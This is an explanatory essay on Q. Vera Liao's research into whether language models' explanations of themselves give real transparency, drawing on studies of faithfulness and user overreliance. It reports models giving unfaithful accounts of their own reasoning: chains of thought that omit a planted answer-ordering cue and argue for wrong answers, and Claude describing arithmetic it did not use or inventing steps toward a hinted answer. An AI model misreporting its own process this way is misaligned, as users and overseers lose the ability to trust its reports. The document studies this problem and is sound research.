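# Q. Vera Liao on Whether Language Models' Explanations of Themselves Provide Transparency

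## Liao's work and what she means by transparency

Q. Vera Liao is a computer scientist who studies how people make sense of artificial intelligence. Much of her recent work concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of it. When a user asks an LLM why it gave an answer, it usually gives a fluent reply in ordinary language, called a self-explanation. Liao argues that nothing guarantees that a self-explanation describes how the model reached its answer, and that people may trust it anyway. If she is right, users can come away from a chatbot's explanation with a wrong idea of how it works.

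Liao trained in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers to suit them. She studied at Tsinghua University and the University of Illinois, then worked at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center, according to her Microsoft Research profile. Her work at IBM contributed to AI Explainability 360, the company's toolkit for explaining models, according to The Gradient's *Vera Liao AI Explainability and Transparency*, the page for a podcast interview with her. She then joined a Microsoft Research group in Montréal working on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI. Michigan Engineering (2025) announced her appointment as an associate professor at the University of Michigan.

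### Transparency for whom, and for what

Liao's main statement on self-explanations is part of *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, a wider research roadmap she wrote with Jennifer Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft Research, an equal co-author. They posted it online in June 2023, and *Harvard Data Science Review* published it on 29 February 2024. They wrote it because they thought transparency, long central to responsible AI, had largely dropped out of the discussion about language models.

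Liao and Vaughan define transparency by its effect on people, rather than by openness in the everyday sense, such as a company publishing its code or data. Transparency means giving people the information they need for an appropriate understanding of a model or system, and what counts as appropriate depends on who they are and what they want to do. Developers may want to know how a language model performed in tests before they decide what to build with it. If they adapt the model to build a search engine, an auditor checking whether the search engine meets some standard may have no use for those test results, because the model has changed since. Someone who wants a silly poem needs to know very little about the model or the search engine.

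On this definition, disclosing how a model works can fail to make it transparent. Liao and Kush Varshney of IBM Research made this point in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), before language models became the main concern. They wrote that exposing a model's internals in full does not guarantee that people will understand them. The roadmap gives an example from Vaughan's earlier work with other colleagues. They showed people the internals of a linear regression, one of the simplest predictive models, and those people became worse at catching its mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

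Liao and Vaughan's use of the word "appropriate" also separates them from companies that treat transparency as a way to win trust. They want transparency to raise trust in systems that deserve it and lower trust in systems that don't. By that standard, an explanation that makes everyone more confident doesn't necessarily provide transparency. Experiments on overreliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, give reason to worry that explanations can raise confidence without providing transparency.

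### What a system does and how it works

Liao and Varshney describe research in which Liao and other collaborators interviewed 20 designers about 16 applications of machine learning and collected the questions that users ask. The resulting question bank has more than 50 questions in nine categories. Some ask about the system's general logic, why it made one prediction rather than another, how well it performs, what data went into it, or what someone can do with its output.

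The roadmap divides this kind of knowledge into functional understanding, which is knowing what a system can do and how to use it, and mechanistic understanding, which is knowing how it works. A person who has learned that a translation program handles news articles well and contracts badly has functional understanding of it, which is enough for many purposes. They would need mechanistic understanding to know what made the program produce a particular word in a contract.

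Liao and Vaughan discuss four ways of providing transparency: documenting a model, publishing evaluation results, communicating uncertainty and providing explanations. They assign explanations to the mechanistic side because explanations are meant to address why a model produced a particular answer. A user can learn from a test result that a model gets 95 answers in 100 right, but not what produced the answer on the screen. Somebody trying to fix a fault in the model needs to know that, and so does somebody who wants to contest a decision.

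In a study Liao co-authored on code-generation tools, people mostly wanted explanations that would help them write better prompts. Knowing generally what the tool could produce and how to change their request was more useful to them than an account of the process behind one particular output. So Liao does not treat mechanistic understanding as something everyone needs more of. She objects to self-explanations when people take them for mechanistic information.

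### Where a self-explanation fits

Before chatbots began to offer explanations of their own, researchers had two main ways of explaining a model. One was to expose the model's workings. This is easy with a small decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions, because an output can be explained by following the branches that led to it. Neural networks, including language models, have no such branches to follow. Researchers have tried to interpret their internal activity instead, for instance by examining "attention weights", numbers that govern how much each part of the input contributes at a given step. Researchers have long disputed whether those weights faithfully explain an output.

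The other way is a post-hoc explanation, which approximates the workings of a finished model from outside. The best-known method is probably LIME, which Liao and Varshney describe. To explain one output, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple linear model that imitates the original on those copies. The weights in the simple model show which features mattered most for inputs close to the one being explained. This method doesn't examine the original model's internals, and the imitation can miss odd cases or even misrepresent what the original computes.

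Liao and Varshney still defend approximate explanations, within limits. A rough rule may be enough for someone who only wants to anticipate the next output, but someone diagnosing a fault may need the real causal chain. Liao and Varshney say developers are responsible for finding out where the approximation fails and telling people.

Self-explanations don't fit neatly into either group. *From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper on the subject by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), attributes their appeal to the drawbacks of the alternatives. Methods like LIME require a great deal of computation on models with hundreds of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's internal computations, produces results that mostly experts can use. A user can get a self-explanation in plain language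 by asking the model one more question.

A model's explanation of itself usually comes after the answer, so it resembles a post-hoc explanation. But LIME at least derives its account from the model's behaviour, because it fits a simple model to match what the original did on altered inputs. When a user types "why?", the reply is more output, and no comparable step ties it to whatever produced the first answer. A chain of thought, the reasoning steps that a model writes out before its answer, is also generated text, though it looks more like the model's actual workings because it comes first. Liao and Vaughan warn against taking either kind of explanation at face value.

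The older technique most similar to a language model explaining itself uses a separate component, trained on explanations written by people, to explain a model's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper that the roadmap relies on, observe that this training favours explanations that people find convincing and doesn't guarantee that they describe the model accurately. Liao and Varshney were referring to a similar technique when they wrote of "a complete approximation". They still thought it could help laypeople get a sense of whether a prediction was valid, so Liao did not object to explanations merely because they failed to reproduce the model's internal workings.

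Explanations in natural language can also be faithful. Some systems first select premises from the input and then derive their answer from those premises, and the roadmap treats the resulting rationales as faithful by design. Jacovi and Goldberg are more cautious, arguing that a claim that a model is interpretable by design still has to be tested.

### Three requirements for a good explanation

Researchers have proposed long lists of qualities that an explanation should have. Liao and Vaughan say that, at a minimum, an explanation should be relatively faithful to how the model actually works, understandable to the person who receives it, and useful for that person's goal. They would apply the same requirements broadly to other forms of transparency, such as documentation.

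An explanation can meet any one of these and fail the others. A complete printout of a network's parameters would be perfectly faithful but would help almost nobody. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly led to the model's output. It highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users would soon reject the outputs with the silly-looking highlights, and they would make better decisions as a result. The explanations would be useful even though they were completely false, since the highlights had nothing to do with how the model produced its output.

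That case shows why explanations have to be judged on faithfulness as well as on whether they help. The word "relatively" also matters. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so strict faithfulness is probably unattainable and we should ask how much is enough. Liao and Vaughan agree, and say the amount depends on the use. A developer debugging a language model may need more than someone chatting with one when little is at stake.

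### An invented example: the refused loan

Self-explanations tend to be understandable and often seem useful. Faithfulness is harder to recognize because other qualities closely resemble it. The following example is invented.

A bank uses a language model to screen loan applications. The bank's rule is that a customer's loan repayments may not exceed half of their income. An applicant earns €2,400 a month, already repays €1,100 and asks for a loan that would add €700. The total would be €1,800, or three quarters of her income, so the bank should refuse, and the model does reject the application. When a loan officer asks why, the model replies that repayments would take up 75% of the applicant's income, which is over the limit.

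This reply is a justification, because it gives reasons why the answer is correct. Suppose the bank's engineers rerun the application, changing one detail at a time. If they delete the existing debts, the model still refuses, but if they restore the debts and change the postcode to one in a richer district, it approves. The refusal therefore depended on the postcode, and the debts had no effect, even though they were a good reason to refuse. The reply is not a faithful explanation, because it gives a false account of how the model reached its answer.

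Kim, Vaughan, Liao and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, an experimental study of the supporting details that chatbots attach to their answers. They call these details explanations, as most people would, but specify that the details describe why an answer is correct and not necessarily why the model gave it.

The reply is also plausible, because the loan officer would find it convincing: it mentions what she would have checked. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as being convincing about the model's output, whether or not the output is correct or the explanation is faithful. A plausible explanation need not be a justification. If the model had replied that the applicant missed three payments last year, when she had missed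 none, an officer in a hurry might have accepted that too. The faithful explanation, that the applicant has the wrong postcode, would have seemed absurd to the officer.

How much the mismatch matters depends on who is asking. An officer who only wants to confirm that the refusal follows the bank's rule has what she needs, and Liao and Vaughan accept that truthful justifications can be useful to people looking for information. The applicant is worse off, because she might spend two years paying down her debts, apply again from the same address and get the same refusal. An auditor looking for discrimination could read a thousand such replies and find only debt ratios. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a more serious situation, in which a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the explanation attached to it. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation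 may be the worst case of all in that situation.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that a model can give a faithful explanation of a wrong answer. Suppose another applicant enters a monthly income of "4.200", with a full stop to mark the thousands, and the model processes it as €4.20. It refuses the loan and gives the low income as the reason. The refusal is a mistake and the reason does not justify it, but the explanation is faithful, and the loan officer can see at once what went wrong.

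## Why a model's explanation may not describe its reasoning

Liao and Vaughan begin their argument about self-explanations in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* by noting that people in 2023 were already asking chatbots why they had given an answer and taking the reply as the explanation. The reply is an explanation in one sense, because a common definition of the word is an answer to a "why" question, and a language model will answer those as readily as any other question.

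A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. Developers train it on existing text and often also on people's judgements of which replies are better. Liao and Vaughan argue that models trained this way learn to produce plausible text without grounding it in facts, and that this includes their explanations. A model can therefore invent a convincing reason for its answer, just as it can invent a court case.

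Training on human judgements may not make a model's explanations faithful to its reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg, writing before chatbots became common, argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they wouldn't need the explanation. For similar reasons, people can't supply correct explanations for a model to learn from. Suppose someone is rating two replies to the question "Why did you recommend this hotel?" They can prefer the clearer reply or the one with better reasons for staying there, but neither preference rewards the model for reporting what actually led to the recommendation.

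Liao and Vaughan write that unfaithful explanations can do more harm than good if people accept them without proper scrutiny. They have reason to expect that people will, since earlier studies found that simply being given an explanation can raise people's trust in a model. They suspect the problem is worse with chatbots, because people treat them as humanlike and companies present them as intelligent. The risk is much lower for someone who checks a model's self-explanation like any other text it generates.

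The lack of a guarantee that self-explanations are faithful doesn't mean they are usually false. The most plausible explanation is often the true one. Suppose a user tells a chatbot to reply in French, then asks why it did so, and it says the user asked for French. If the user deletes the instruction and the next reply is in English, the explanation was right. But a false explanation could sound just as plausible, so finding out how often self-explanations are false requires testing them.

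### The doctor and the teacher

The roadmap reprints a test that Bubeck and colleagues ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 in early 2023. The user asked for a Portuguese translation of "The doctor is here", and GPT-4 used the masculine word for doctor, "médico", rather than the feminine "médica". When the user asked why, GPT-4 replied that the English sentence didn't specify the doctor's gender and that the default form in Portuguese is usually masculine, and it also gave the feminine version. The user then asked which professions have a feminine default, and GPT-4 listed nurse, teacher, secretary and actress.

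In a new session, the user asked for a translation of "The teacher is here". If GPT-4 used default forms, and the default for "teacher" was feminine, it should have used "professora". It used the masculine "professor" instead, and explained that the default gender for nouns is usually masculine.

Bubeck and colleagues found that GPT-4 lacked what they call "process consistency". Its explanations of the same kind of task could contradict one another from one input to the next, often because each justified a different output. The researchers also found explanations that were implausible or didn't fit the output they were supposed to explain.

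The translation example is weaker than it first looks. Both translations are masculine and both explanations appeal to a masculine default, but the list of feminine professions doesn't fit that default. GPT-4 may have used the masculine by default and made a mistake about Portuguese when the user asked for exceptions. "Actress" is a poor exception because the English word already refers to a woman. The other three are jobs that people stereotypically associate with women. If such associations also influenced the translations, the explanation about grammar left out a real cause. A few more translations would have helped to settle this. If GPT-4 had used the feminine for "The nurse is here", a masculine default could not have fully explained its translations.

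The example shows that a user who believed everything in the first session would have made a wrong prediction about the second, but it can't show how common such failures were. A contradiction can also have a fairly innocent cause. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), which reports contradictions in newer models, acknowledges that a change of wording may change which facts a model recalls. The example also comes from an early version of GPT-4, predating the paper Bubeck and colleagues published on 22 March 2023. They warned that its outputs might not replicate because development had continued.

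Liao and Vaughan also asked ChatGPT "why" questions in several tasks. They found that it often gave a justification that had little to do with its internal process, such as the purpose its recommendation would serve. For example, a chatbot might say it suggested a packing list to help the user stay organized, which explains what the list is for but not what led the model to suggest it. Liao and Vaughan don't report how many replies were like this, so this is best read as an informal observation.

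### Reasoning written before the answer

A model's chain of thought can influence its answer, because each new token depends on the text so far. It therefore seems to deserve more trust than an explanation given afterwards, but Liao and Vaughan argue against taking it at face value. They cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who tested whether models would mention an influence that the researchers had planted.

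*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes one test in which researchers reordered the options of multiple-choice questions in the prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position, but their chains of thought never mentioned the ordering. When the pattern favoured a wrong answer, the models still wrote detailed arguments for it. A reader would have thought the model had chosen the answer on its merits.

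This is better evidence than the translations because the researchers controlled the cause. They could compare a model's answers with and without the pattern, see that the pattern changed the answers, and then check whether the chain of thought mentioned it. They didn't need access to the model's internals.

According to the roadmap, the study shows that a chain of thought "does not reflect the true reasons" for a model's output. That claim is more general than the evidence supports. The study showed that two models, both now long out of date, could omit a decisive influence from their chains of thought when researchers had built that influence into the prompt. Tests like this mostly plant one known cue and measure one behaviour chosen in advance, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out. Their results therefore don't show how often a chain of thought is unfaithful in ordinary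 use.

A chain of thought that omits an influence may still have helped produce the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes several ways a hint might affect a model, such as changing how it frames the question early in its chain of thought. The later steps could then lead to the answer much as they appear to, and only the reason for that framing would be missing. That is still a serious gap for someone deciding whether to trust the answer. But a researcher trying to make models more faithful would want to know whether the reasoning was real but incomplete or was made up to fit a conclusion.

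### How faithful is faithful enough?

Liao and Vaughan want researchers to make explanations more faithful, whether the model generates them directly or another method produces them. In earlier work, Liao and other colleagues argued that people explain things by first gathering reasons, then selecting and presenting the ones that suit the listener. Techniques for exposing a model's workings usually deal only with the gathering. A chatbot explaining itself is very good at presenting reasons, but nothing guarantees that it has gathered the right ones.

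Researchers also need ways to audit explanations, but when Liao and Vaughan wrote the roadmap there was no agreed measure of faithfulness. Instead, they usually looked for signs that an explanation was unfaithful. Two models that behave identically might have different explanations, or an explanation might change a lot when the input and output barely change. An explanation might also lead people to expect behaviour that the model doesn't show on new inputs, as happened with the Portuguese teacher.

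These checks can prove an explanation unfaithful, but passing them doesn't prove it faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think that collecting counterexamples is unproductive, because any explanation simpler than the model will have some, so finding one tells us little we didn't already know. They argue that a large network can process its inputs in vastly more ways than a short explanation can distinguish, so by the pigeonhole principle, some different processes must share an explanation. For some inputs, the explanation will therefore differ from what the model did.

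They would prefer a standard that lets researchers say when a method is faithful enough to be useful in practice. Faithfulness could then vary by model and task. A method might be faithful when a model judges whether film reviews are positive, but not when the model answers questions. Faithfulness could also vary between groups of similar inputs, so people could rely on the explanations for some inputs and disregard them for others.

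Liao and Vaughan also want the standard to depend on the use. They call for research that defines different types of "faithfulness gaps" and examines how each affects people with different purposes. Marasović, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, similarly suggests in a talk abstract that it may be worth asking when unfaithfulness matters, since people work together well enough despite imperfect insight into their own thinking.

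The invented bank from the loan example shows why one overall score would not be enough. Suppose its engineers check the model's explanations for 1,000 refusals by removing the detail each explanation gives as the reason and seeing whether the decision changes. It changes in 970 cases, so the explanations look 97% faithful. But all 30 failures come from a poor district with only 60 of the refused applicants, where the postcode often decided the outcome. Half of the explanations given to people in that district are false. These explanations might be good enough for a developer who wants to know whether the model reads incomes correctly, but an auditor looking for discrimination could not rely on them, because they fail in the cases she cares about.

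Even this check has a flaw. It is a version of what Jacovi and Goldberg call erasure, which relies on the assumption that parts of the input contribute independently to the output. They describe that assumption without necessarily endorsing it. Suppose an applicant has heavy debts and a recent bankruptcy, and the model would refuse the loan for either one. If the engineers remove the debts from the application, they will see the model still refuse and might wrongly conclude that the debts played no part.

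The roadmap gives other reasons why auditing language models is hard. Outside researchers often can't see a proprietary model's parameters, and its outputs alone may not be enough. The same prompt can produce different outputs, so a single changed answer is weak evidence and researchers have to repeat the test. Researchers also don't know whether a model uses the same internal process for different tasks. If it doesn't, a good result on loan applications is not evidence that its explanations of translations are accurate.

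Jacovi and Goldberg rule out measuring faithfulness by people's opinions of an explanation or their performance with it. Researchers can still pursue Liao and Vaughan's interest in users if they first experiment on the model to measure the gap between its explanation and its reasoning, and then study how that gap harms the people who rely on the explanation.

Bringing people into the evaluation of models is a theme of Liao's wider work. Her abstract for Georgia Tech's *Interactive Computing Spring Seminar* describes a gap between computer systems, which follow precise and formal principles, and human needs, which are fluid and depend on context. She tries to narrow this gap partly by changing how researchers evaluate models. In July 2023, she gave a talk at a machine learning conference called *Human-Centered AI Transparency*, almost the same title as the roadmap's. Her interview with The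 Gradient includes a segment on the faithfulness of language models.

Under a graded standard, someone still has to decide how faithful an explanation must be for each use. The roadmap sets no threshold for any use, so a company could call its explanations faithful enough without saying for what. Researchers have since proposed measures that could help. *Walk the Talk?*, for instance, compares the concepts that an explanation implies were influential with those that actually influenced the answer.

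### Other ways to explain an answer

Liao and Vaughan want researchers to distinguish the types of explanation and say where each is suitable and what can go wrong with it, rather than set a single standard for what counts as an explanation. A justification can be useful if it is truthful. GPT-4's reply about the doctor is a doubtful account of how it translated the sentence, but the user learned from it that the English didn't specify the doctor's gender, and what the feminine form was. Someone writing about a female doctor needs to know that, and can check it in a dictionary without knowing anything about GPT-4.

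Some applications can offer explanations that don't come from the model alone. A search engine that uses a language model to write answers from web results can link to the results it used, and Liao and Vaughan count those links as a form of explanation. These explanations can also be unfaithful. The roadmap cites a study which found that such search engines often made unsupported statements and gave inaccurate citations. A reader can open a link and check whether the page supports the answer, but that won't show whether the model used the page.

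In other cases the model is only part of what needs explaining. Suppose an assistant buys something through an online shopping service. To explain the purchase, it may have to say which products and prices the service offered, as well as how the model came to request that one. Even a perfectly faithful account of the model's own process would leave out the service's part in the purchase.

The roadmap also favours giving users of code-generation tools the help with prompts they wanted. A programmer can try a suggested change to her prompt straight away and loses only a few minutes if it is wrong. She has no comparably quick way to check a model's explanation of why it wrote the code it did.

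## How explanations change what users trust

Liao and Vaughan worry that people will trust a chatbot more just because it explains itself, especially if they think of it as humanlike. Some of the studies they cite in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* found that even meaningless explanations could influence people. Other experiments, mostly with simpler AI systems, repeatedly found that explanations made people more likely to follow a wrong output. Researchers have suggested that this happened because the explanations were too complex for people to spot mistakes in, and because people loosely associate explainable systems with trustworthy ones.

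The roadmap's point about humanlike chatbots is a conjecture. Liao and Vaughan later helped test the more basic claim that explanations raise trust whether or not a language model deserves it. They worked with Sunnie Kim, Tania Lombrozo and Olga Russakovsky of Princeton University on the two studies that Kim and colleagues published in 2025.

### How people read ChatGPT's explanations

The first study had 16 participants, half of whom knew a lot about language models. Each spent about an hour on a video call in June 2024, using ChatGPT to answer three factual or mathematical questions while thinking aloud. They then repeated the questions with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT it was wrong.

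In the first round, ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 of 48 cases. Participants accepted the wrong answer in nine of the 13, with an average confidence of 6.15 out of 7. The follow-up prompts rarely helped. Participants kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, although their confidence rose in 19 and fell in eight.

Nine of the 16 thought that ChatGPT's responses included a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached its answers. Four of them thought so because the responses showed step-by-step working, and two others because the responses cited sources. One of those two regarded a citation as an explanation in itself, because it implied that the information had come from the cited source.

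A few participants, most of them knowledgeable about language models, rejected this reading. One said that the explanations describe "how a normal person would reach the answer", which is not how ChatGPT reaches it. Kim and colleagues say that people who knew little about language models were especially likely to think the explanations faithful. But at least four of the nine were in the high-knowledge group, so knowledge did not reliably prevent this belief. A sample of 16 can't show how common the belief is among users.

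### Right and wrong answers

The second study was an experiment with 308 adults in the United States. Each answered eight factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional language model. Theta was right on four questions and wrong on four. In each set of four, one response gave only the answer, one added an explanation, one added links to sources and one added both. Participants could open the links but were not supposed to search the web themselves, and nobody told them whether their answers were right.

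The researchers made the questions hard on purpose. They took facts, such as the share of South Americans who live in Brazil, from two National Geographic Kids books and kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. For each question, they had ChatGPT explain why the right answer was correct and then, separately, why the wrong answer was correct.

When Theta's responses had no sources, adding an explanation raised people's accuracy from 67.2% to 78.2% if Theta was right and lowered it from 21.8% to 17.2% if Theta was wrong. In both cases, people agreed with Theta more often. The 4.6-point drop is small and would be weak evidence alone, but explanations also lowered accuracy on wrong answers when the responses had sources, from 31.8% to 23.1%.

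Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer. On average, they rated explanations without sources about the same whether the answer was right (5.52 out of 7) or wrong (5.51). Explanations also made people more confident in their own answers and less inclined to ask Theta follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong, 65% of people who saw only the answer wanted to ask one, compared with 28% of those who also saw an explanation.

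### More overreliance, but better answers

These results don't mean that people would do better without explanations. Theta was wrong half the time, far more often than the best models, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. People gain more from agreeing with a model that is right more often.

The first two columns of figures below come from the experiment. We calculated the other two by assuming that these averages would stay the same however often the model was right.

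| Response | Users' accuracy when the model is right | Users' accuracy when the model is wrong | Overall, if the model is right 50% of the time | Overall, if the model is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

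If a model is right 90% of the time, users who see its explanations get about 72% of the questions right (0.9 × 78.2 + 0.1 × 17.2), while users who see only its answers get about 63%. Explanations help overall once the model is right more than about 30% of the time, because they raise users' accuracy by 11 points when the model is right and lower it by 4.6 points when the model is wrong.

Overreliance can therefore rise while total accuracy improves. Over 1,000 questions, explanations would lead people to accept 99 more right answers and about five more wrong ones. That would help in a pub quiz, but explanations would do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer were more than about 21 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, which is plausible when the question is whether two medicines are safe to take together.

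The assumption behind the calculation is doubtful. People who found that a model was nearly always right would probably accept more of its answers even without explanations, so adding explanations would increase acceptance by less. The questions were also unusual, because the wrong answers tended to sound more likely than the right ones. When Theta gave only an answer, people agreed with it 78.2% of the time if it was wrong and 67.2% if it was right.

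### Sources, contradictions and doubt

Links to sources did more to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Compared with the answer alone, they raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. But when the response also included an explanation, people disagreed with wrong answers 23.1% of the time, barely more than the 21.8% when they saw the answer alone.

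Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. People who check sources may be more careful in general, so the links may not explain the whole difference. These links were also real and mostly accurate, which isn't true of every link a chatbot provides.

Contradictions also helped people notice mistakes. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed in other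 ways. The researchers suggest that software could detect contradictions and highlight them for users. This wouldn't help with wrong explanations that are consistent, which people in the experiment believed most.

Expressions of uncertainty can also change how much users rely on a model. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 404 people. Those who saw a language model express uncertainty about medical questions relied less on its wrong answers and gave more accurate answers themselves. The effect was clearest when the model used the first person, as in the paper's title.

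### When people can judge for themselves

Later studies suggest that the effect of an explanation depends heavily on what else people can use to judge the answer. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, asked 205 people how much they trusted 40 answers, each with an explanation. A model had written explanations to make the 30 wrong answers convincing. In about 65% of cases, people said they judged mainly by the explanation, and their trust then averaged 4.53 out of 7 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When they relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76.

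This resembles the near-identical ratings Theta's explanations received, but Fan and colleagues had filtered out the least trustworthy-seeming explanations before the study began, so their results describe persuasive explanations, which may not be typical. Every answer came with an explanation, so the study can't show how much trust the explanations added.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, did compare answers with and without arguments. They collected 3,000 ratings, on a five-point scale, of how plausible people found answers to common-sense questions after reading arguments by OpenAI's GPT-4o. An argument for a wrong answer raised its rating by almost half a point, while an argument for a right answer lowered it by 0.26 points on one set of questions and 0.44 on another. The researchers suggest that people began to doubt an obvious answer when they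 saw someone arguing for it. Theta's users mostly didn't know the answers, so they had less certainty for an argument to weaken.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who read a language model's explanations followed AI predictions more often, but their decisions were no more accurate on average. Fewer people outperformed the AI when given persuasive explanations than when given neutral ones or none.

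The best results for explanations come from questions on the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations by a language model raised people's agreement with right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%. The explanations also helped people recover from wrong answers more often, 47.5% of the time instead of 27.5%. An LSAT question usually includes a passage, so a careful reader can check each step of the explanation against it, whereas a fact such as the population of Brazil can't be checked by reasoning alone.

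Having evidence at hand seems to help in the same way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study in which people could easily read the relevant documents. Explanations did not increase overreliance in that study, and people often used the documents to catch persuasive but misleading explanations. Users can't check a model's self-explanations this way, because they have no document that records how the model reached its answer.

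### Explanations of the model itself

The main limit of Kim and colleagues' experiment is that it tested justifications of answers, so it supports Liao's worry about self-explanations only indirectly. The researchers chose the answers that ChatGPT justified, so its paragraphs couldn't have been faithful accounts of how it reached them. The same is true of the arguments that Fan, Palta and their colleagues used. Herrewijnen and colleagues, who want to judge self-explanations partly by the decisions they support, cite both studies as evidence that people find self-explanations persuasive even when the model is wrong. But a good argument for an answer can persuade people who have no opinion about how the model works.

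People sometimes confuse an explanation of an answer with an account of how the model reached it. Nine people in the think-aloud study took ordinary ChatGPT responses as partly an account of how ChatGPT produced them. One participant in the experiment complained that one-sentence answers "did not explain how Theta arrived at its conclusion", as if the longer responses had.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek R1. R1 writes a long chain of thought, and half of the answers shown were wrong. One group of 25 people saw R1's chain of thought, and another saw an argument that a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards to support R1's answer. Participants said whether each explanation helped them understand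 how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of V3's arguments, but for only 56.5% of R1's chains of thought.

People felt they learned most about the process from V3's text, even though V3 had no part in choosing the answers. R1's chain of thought came before its answer and could have influenced it. Some people may have understood the question as asking how to solve the problem, which a tidy argument would explain better than a long, messy chain of thought. Even so, this result is closer to Liao's worry than any result about justifications alone.

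The same study gives weaker evidence that chains of thought cause overreliance. Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought make people accept answers whether or not they are right. But in their figures, chains of thought raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 75.0% and left acceptance of wrong ones at 54%. V3's arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%, a difference of about four answers in the roughly 100 that each group judged.

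A third group saw arguments for and against each answer, and accepted only 46.9% of the wrong answers and 67.7% of the right ones. Showing both sides looks promising for people who can't solve a problem themselves. It may not suit people who already have a good idea of the answer, since Palta and colleagues found that it lowered the ratings of right answers by about 0.7 points and hardly changed those of wrong ones.

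*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that people who read a model's self-explanation predicted its answers to altered versions of the same question more accurately and with more confidence. The benefit depended on how the researchers altered the questions. At least some self-explanations therefore contain information about a model's behaviour, and some of the confidence they inspire is deserved. But people can often predict a model correctly without knowing about every influence on it. A loan officer at the invented bank who believed its model's explanations would have been right about most refusals but wrong about half of those in the poor district.

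## How her view compares with research on faithfulness

Since Liao and Vaughan published their roadmap, researchers have tested the faithfulness of many more self-explanations, mostly in two ways. They change the input and check whether the model's answer changes as its explanation implies it should, or they examine the model's internal activity while it produces the answer.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure that changing the input can expose. An incomplete explanation leaves out something that influenced the answer, while an unsound one cites something that didn't. The invented bank's model failed in both ways when it cited the applicant's debts and left out her postcode.

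### Looking inside the model

The best-known example of the second method comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). The company's researchers traced the internal activity of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the total and one that worked out the last digit exactly. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

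Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic. This closely fits Liao and Vaughan's argument, because a model can learn to write a good explanation of a task without learning to describe its own method.

The same research also found a faithful explanation. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found a step from its chain of thought in its internal activity. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no sign of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led to the hinted answer.

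This method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even for short prompts, so failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one. Understanding the results for a prompt of a few dozen words also takes hours of human work, so nobody could check a bank's refusals this way one by one.

### Predicting a model's other answers

The largest test considered here comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), in which Mayne, Kang and colleagues assess explanations without examining the model's internals. They argue that older tests are becoming less useful because planted cues sway newer models less often, and they quote Anthropic's 2025 admission that it lacked "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Their test instead measures simulatability, which is how well an observer who has read an explanation can predict the model's answers to related questions.

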